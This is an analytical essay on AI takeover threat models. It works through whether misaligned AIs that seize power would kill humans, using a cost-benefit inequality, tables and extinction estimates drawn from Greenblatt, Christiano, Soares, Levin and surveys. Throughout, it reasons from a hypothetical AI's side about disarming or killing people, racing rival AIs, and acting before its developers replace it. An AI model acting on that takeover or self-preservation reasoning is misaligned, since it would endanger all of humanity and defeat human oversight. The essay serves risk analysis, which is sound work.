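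Whether a weak AI still fighting humans would kill them depends on r, the amount by which killing people would lower its chance of losing. Suppose humans have a 10% chance of defeating it. If mass killing would cut that to 8%, r is 2%. Leaving people alive then loses the AI 2% of everything on average, and no weak motive for sparing them can make up for that. If mass killing would instead unite the survivors and raise their chance to 12%, r is minus 2%, and the AI holds back even if it would rather have people gone.

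The table gives each term in parts per trillion and keeps r and a the same where the situation doesn't change them.

| Situation | c | r | a | v must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One secure, patient AI | 16 | 101 | 0.1 | 117 |
| Two equal AIs racing without an agreement | 167 billion | 101 | 0.1 | 167 billion |
| Two equal AIs with an enforced agreement | 18 | 101 | 0.1 | 119 |
| Weak AI, if killing lowers its risk of defeat by two points | 16 | 20 billion | 0.1 | 20 billion |
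| Weak AI, if killing raises its risk of defeat by two points | 16 | −20 billion | 0.1 | −20 billion |

Greenblatt and one of his commenters disagree about which of the last two rows is more realistic. The commenter thinks that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that once it had enough robots, killing nearly everyone would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replies that in *AI 2027*, a published scenario of how AI might develop, killing people at the end made almost no difference to the AIs' prospects. Killing them earlier, he says, would have risked a stronger response while the AIs were gaining power anyway. He also asks whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's odds any more than killing 30%.

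His answer is convincing for an AI whose power is growing steadily and safely, but less so for one that expects its developers to replace it soon, because that AI could lose its chance to act by waiting.

If a secure AI has even a slight motive to spare humans, that motive outweighs the incentives to eliminate them. In a race without an agreement, the incentives to eliminate them are stronger. During a fight, which side is stronger depends on whether killing humans helps the AI win.

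### Why unknown motives don't cancel

We can't conclude that the weak motives on each side cancel just because nobody knows their sizes, even if our ignorance is perfectly balanced.

Suppose an AI's motive for sparing humans could be worth anything from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁶ of its total future resources, with every power of ten equally likely, and the same is independently true of its motive for eliminating them. These ranges are invented, but they favour neither side. The two motives would be within a factor of two of each other only about 5% of the time, and one would be more than ten times as large as the other 84% of the time. So the AI would nearly always have a clear preference, even if we couldn't predict what it was.

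If the two motives cancelled exactly, v would be zero, and the AI would still let people die for whatever it gained by not waiting. In the example of the secure AI, the motive for sparing people must exceed the motive for eliminating them by 117 parts per trillion. With the ranges above, it does so only about 27% of the time, although each motive is equally likely to be the larger one. Having no reason to think either motive is stronger therefore favours elimination somewhat, and how much depends on how the likely sizes of the motives compare with c + r + a.

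Counting motives is just as misleading. A single motive for sparing humans worth 1,000 parts per trillion outweighs nine motives for elimination worth one part per trillion each. When sizes vary this much, the largest motive usually outweighs all the others together, so having more motives helps a side mainly by making it more likely to have the largest one. If an AI had six independent motives to kill and three to spare, with sizes drawn from the same range, the largest would be a motive to kill two times out of three. But the real motives don't have sizes from the same range. The fear of a human-built rival can be worth a hundredth of everything at stake before the AI disarms people and almost nothing afterwards.

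A commenter on Greenblatt's notes uses a version of the cancelling argument against the hope that aliens or other outsiders will pay for human survival. Pascal's wager is an argument for believing in God for the sake of a possible reward, but there are many possible gods, and they might want different things. Similarly, some outsiders might pay for free, living humans, while others would prefer perfectly preserved copies. The commenter thinks the chance that payments lead an AI to let people simply live is below 10%. Greenblatt replies that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for humans as death.

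He is right that the highest bid matters, not the average of all possible bids. But a buyer who wants copies only has to be content with something less than living people; it doesn't have to wish anyone harm.

### Other ways to satisfy the same motives

An AI can often satisfy its motives for killing or sparing people by other means. If it fears people, it can disarm and guard them. If a rival could take a tenth of everything, guarding people reduces r from a billion parts per trillion to 101 parts per trillion, so killing them would gain the AI only about a ten-billionth more than guarding them. If the AI wants something from people, it may be able to get it from brain scans and let their bodies die.

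Disarming people removes most of what is usually the strongest reason to kill them. Scans weaken only the motives for sparing people that don't depend on their being alive, such as curiosity and some kinds of payment, but these may be a large part of the total. Greenblatt, when asked why he thinks an AI would have a small motive to keep people alive, attributes roughly 60% of it to trade and 40% to the AI's own concern.

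The commenter who compared the buyers to gods thinks scans also leave the AI with more options. The AI could sell the scans to almost anyone, and could rebuild the solar system for a buyer who wanted living humans. It would lose only the few buyers who insisted on the unbroken original.

Greenblatt thinks the AI would save very little by choosing scans. It would have to gather people alive whether it scanned them or sheltered them, and he expects the delays to be comparable. Suppose scanning everyone takes ten days and moving them into shelters takes twelve. The two extra days would lose the AI about one part per trillion, so it would choose shelters if living people were worth even slightly more than that to it or its buyers. This is a good reply if the AI can build shelters almost as fast as scanners. If shelters took a year longer, the loss would be 200 parts per trillion.

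Some scans would count as survival. Greenblatt says that storing people and never running them is death, but he expects that an AI with any motive to run them would do so, because running them takes so few resources. Another commenter suspects that many people, especially religious ones, would fear having their uploaded minds kept in a zoo by aliens more than they fear death.

### Early dangers and late rewards

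An AI's reasons to kill humans are strongest in the first months, when humans can still fight, when feeding them takes the largest share of its energy, and when any delay would set it back in a race. Rewards for sparing them would come much later, perhaps after millions of years.

The wait hardly matters to a very patient AI. But if an AI discounts the future at 0.0012% a year, a month's delay loses it one part in a million. A payment worth 1,000 parts per trillion when it arrives in a million years is worth only 0.006 parts per trillion to that AI today. It might still keep people alive because it cares about them now, but not for the payment.

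The AI would also have to decide before it knew who the buyers were, or whether trade without contact makes sense. Greenblatt thinks it could plausibly work this out before its industry killed anyone, though he admits this is harder to rely on if the best way to take over involves killing people.

Because death is irreversible, people survive only if the reasons for sparing them outweigh the reasons for killing them at every stage. If there were five separate stages and people had a 90% chance of surviving each, their overall chance would be 59%. A commenter on *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of polls posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, similarly regards outcomes in which an AI keeps a powerless humanity alive as unstable, arguing that people who have no power, have no use and are in the way end up dead.

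Multiplying the chances exaggerates the danger, because the stages aren't independent. An AI that had a reason to spare people in its second year will probably still have it in its tenth. Sparing them also becomes easier, since the AI has already moved its industry and a later rival would find less to take. Most of the danger therefore comes early, and the main threat after that is a change in what the AI wants.

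Irreversibility can also protect people. Suppose an AI hasn't yet worked out what living humans are worth to it. It sees a 10% chance that they are worth 1,000 parts per trillion, a 20% chance that they are worth minus 1,000, and a 70% chance that they are worth nothing. The average is minus 100, so if it had to decide today, it would kill them. But if it can keep them in a shelter for 20 parts per trillion until it knows, and then spare them only if they turn out to be valuable, it gains 80 on average. It therefore waits, though there is a 90% chance that it will then kill them.

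### When there are many AIs

With more AIs, it becomes more likely that at least one would gain from mass killing. If ten AIs each had an independent 5% chance of gaining from it, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would. The commenter who expects weak AIs to kill nearly everyone doubts that the number of AIs matters, arguing that almost any AI that still had to worry about humans would benefit. Greenblatt replies that killing might help one AI even if it wouldn't help another in a different situation.

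As the number of AIs grows, it also becomes more likely that at least one cares about people, but protecting people is harder than killing them. An AI that wants to kill needs only a suitable weapon, whereas one that wants to protect people must stop all the others or compensate them for holding back. This favours the killers during a war. Once the AIs can enforce agreements, an AI that cares can compensate the others for letting humans survive. The total compensation doesn't rise with the number of AIs, because a 30-day pause loses them a combined 16 parts per trillion of the universe however they divide it.

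However, the amount each AI can spend falls as the number of AIs grows. If ten equal AIs share everything, one that would give up a billionth of its own holdings to spare humans can spend 100 parts per trillion of the total, which is plenty. If a thousand share everything, it can spend only one part per trillion, and about sixteen AIs with the same motive would have to contribute together. An AI that wanted humans dead could also offer resources to get its way, so the AIs that wanted to spare humans would have to offer more.

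Two comments under *But why would the AI kill us?* are less hopeful about such agreements. One describes AIs that divide up the universe and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. The other predicts that competing AIs would work together to disempower humans, just as colonial powers took other peoples' land while fighting one another. Disempowering people wouldn't necessarily mean killing them, though. And humanity would be left out by oversight only if every AI forgot, because one that cared could ask for a clause on human survival and offer something in return.

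### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt made numerical estimates based on considerations like these in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research. His figures assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. He counts humanity as extinct if everyone is dead within 300 years because of the takeover.

1. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, because of impatience, a race or a failure to act on it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
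2. He sees perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. A large motive would usually overcome those obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. The chance that the motive exists and is enough rises to 72%.
3. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly. Allowing for this, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at about 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. On average, expansion kills around 30% of people.
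4. An active wish to kill or transform people adds an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.
5. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself kills 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

If the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction is

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 22%

Greenblatt rounds this to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die, which adds about 25 percentage points. So on average, he expects around 50% of people to die.

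The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time. This new calculation treats the causes as independent and keeps Greenblatt's other proportions, including extinction in three of every five cases where expansion kills a large fraction of people.

| Change | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| Small motives exist in 50% of cases instead of 85% | 37% | 67% |
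| Small motives exist in 15% of cases | 52% | 83% |
| Small motives fail in 40% of cases instead of 15% | 33% | 62% |
| Takeover is twice as deadly | 27% | 67% |
| Wishes to kill are twice as common | 26% | 53% |

The chance that small motives exist affects extinction most. The table probably understates this effect, because Greenblatt expects an AI with no motive to spare people to kill all of them, not just a large fraction. The deadliness of the takeover has a large effect on how many people die, but a much smaller effect on whether anyone survives.

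Greenblatt's figure of 25% for deaths during takeover is based partly on human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. One commenter objects that coup leaders want a population to rule over and have to worry about sanctions, neither of which need apply to an AI. Another suggests that an AI might start a nuclear war to take over quickly. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than 25% of people. The objection about coups is strong, because the main reason coups kill so few people may not apply to an AI. It doesn't show that an AI would gain by killing more people, but it makes 25% look more like a guess than an estimate from history.

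### Is 85% too high?

Commenters dispute the most influential number more than any other. One thinks Greenblatt confuses caring slightly about something with spending a little on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that likes having humans around might always prefer another galaxy. A second commenter adds that an AI might give small shares of its resources to so many causes that human survival wouldn't be worth losing whole galaxies.

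Greenblatt replies that he means an AI that would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however rich it turned out to be. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. But he concedes that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged wouldn't keep humans alive.

The strength of the incentive also depends on whether an AI thinks in absolute amounts or in shares. Another comment estimates that the matter needed to keep one person in minimal comfort, about eight tonnes, could do as much computing in a second as all existing computers could do in three billion years. An AI that thinks in absolute amounts might treat that as a decisive reason to get rid of people. As a share of the matter in the solar system, though, the amount is tiny, since eight tonnes for each of eight billion people adds up to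 an asteroid about four kilometres across.

The critics are right that a slight preference for humans isn't enough, so supporting the 85% estimate requires separate evidence that AIs will reserve a share of their resources for some concerns or treat them as limits on what they may do. People often do both. It is unknown whether training produces the same habit in AIs, and the answer matters more to the estimate than any calculation of sunlight or delay.

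Greenblatt later became less confident. In a comment, he put the chance that AIs care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive at 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at 75%, provided that the AIs care about trade without contact and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If those conditions always held and the two figures were independent, the chance that AIs have at least one of these motives would be 84%, almost the same as before. If the conditions held only half the time, it would be 59%. Greenblatt also says the two are correlated, because evidence that humans would spend resources to save other humans is also some evidence about AIs. This correlation lowers the combined chance further.

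In the same comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of all people from about 25% to 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25%. If the extinction figure covers only expansion, his other estimates bring the total to about 32%.

His views had changed before. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first put the chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then at about a third, and later at 20%. He still had no direct evidence about such an AI's motives, so these shifts give an idea of how rough the numbers are.

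### Other people's estimates

Christiano's 50% is for a takeover that kills billions. Two or three billion deaths would be enough, so his figure is consistent with an average death toll well below Greenblatt's 50% of all people. He expects deaths from conflict between AIs, from weak AIs during a takeover, and from AIs with odd preferences, such as impatience or a dislike of humans. He thinks each of these is more likely than the standard argument's scenario, in which an AI is indifferent to humans and kills them for their resources.

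Another of his estimates looks much more pessimistic only because it measures something different. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he gives a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The 20% includes deaths from any cause, so dividing it by the 22% to get 91% doesn't give the chance that a takeover kills most people. If he still thinks half of takeovers would kill most people, takeover accounts for about 11 of the 20 percentage points.

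Soares gives no figure. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that every plausible future he can see for humanity involves something he would count as death, though he accepts that aliens might later restore people from stored brain scans. Replying to Greenblatt's notes, he says that weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, and he doubts that trade is more than 50% likely to save people. He and Greenblatt disagree partly about what to call death. If an AI scans everyone, destroys their bodies and later runs the scans, Soares calls it death, while Greenblatt calls it survival for those who would accept it on reflection. They also disagree about how often an AI would choose to leave people physically alive.

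The lowest figure for motives to spare people comes from a commenter on the Redwood Research notes, who gives at most a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little. The commenter assigns about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to aliens. With Greenblatt's other inputs, a 15% chance of small motives to spare people means a takeover kills 83% of people on average.

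The commenter's reason for the first 1% is that making an AI care about humans in a way that survives superintelligence would require alignment to go very well, and if it had gone that well, there would probably have been no takeover. A takeover is therefore evidence that the AI doesn't care. This argument applies more strongly to kindness that developers tried to instil than to kindness that the AI picked up from human writing. The latter could be strong enough to keep people alive but too weak to stop the AI from seizing power, so 1% looks too low.

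John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expects an outcome closer to all or nothing. He gives a 29% chance that humanity dies out or survives only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures don't assume a takeover. If one happens, he expects it to kill about 89% of people on average. His numbers imply a takeover chance of roughly 37%, if nearly all the deaths he expects come from takeovers and the middle cases kill half of humanity on average.

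Levin doubts that people would stand by while an AI's industry slowly made Earth unlivable. He thinks they would fight back desperately, and either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also thinks that once armies, hospitals and power grids fail, deaths rise very suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few crashes have exactly the force that kills half the passengers. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its losses in galaxies, since current models often defy people when they lapse into something like hallucination or malice.

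His point about resistance is strong if the AI starts expanding rapidly before it has disarmed humans, but weaker if it disarms them first, since people who can't threaten it give it little reason to exterminate them. The airliner comparison supports the idea that intermediate outcomes are rare, but it can't show which extreme is more likely. The argument from irrationality is harder to answer because the inequality doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't act sensibly on its own motives. Estimates of those motives are little help in predicting what such an AI will do.

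The December 2025 polls covered artificial general intelligence (AGI) without assuming that it would take over. The median answer from 12 people was a 15% chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%, but the last three polls had only five to seven responses each. If every catastrophe involved a takeover, these medians would imply that about half of takeovers cause mass death, as Christiano's figure does. With so few answers, the match may be a coincidence.

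The polls are more useful for showing how loosely people use the word "doom". Respondents chose the mildest outcome they would call doom from a scale that ran from a suffering catastrophe to a world where everyone is better off but less equal. About 80% of the 21 respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom. The polls' author did, and put the chance of catastrophe at 15%. That 15% rested partly on an estimate that a month's delay would lose an AI about one part in a trillion, a sixteenth of the figure from Ord's rate.

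Larger surveys aren't conditional on a takeover either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100. An earlier survey, cited in *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, found medians of 12% among experts and 2% among superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) for a catastrophe of at least that size. The medians for extinction were 3% and 0.4%, a quarter and a fifth as high. These ratios don't fit Levin's all-or-nothing pattern, though the catastrophes may include accidents and misuse as well as takeovers.

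| Estimate | What it assumes | Outcome | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, original | Takeover | Everyone dead within 300 years | about 25% |
| Greenblatt, original | Takeover | Average share of people who die | about 50% |
| Christiano | Takeover | Billions die | about 50% |
| Levin | Takeover | Average share of people who die | about 89% |
| Levin | No takeover assumed | Extinction, or a tiny captive remnant | 29% |
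| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | AGI | Catastrophe with mass loss of life | 15% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Rapid AI progress up to 2030 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The chance of takeover implied by an extinction forecast also depends on how deadly a takeover would be. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. If extinction comes only through takeover, his forecast implies a takeover chance of more than 40% using Greenblatt's original 25%, or at least about 13% using Levin's figures.
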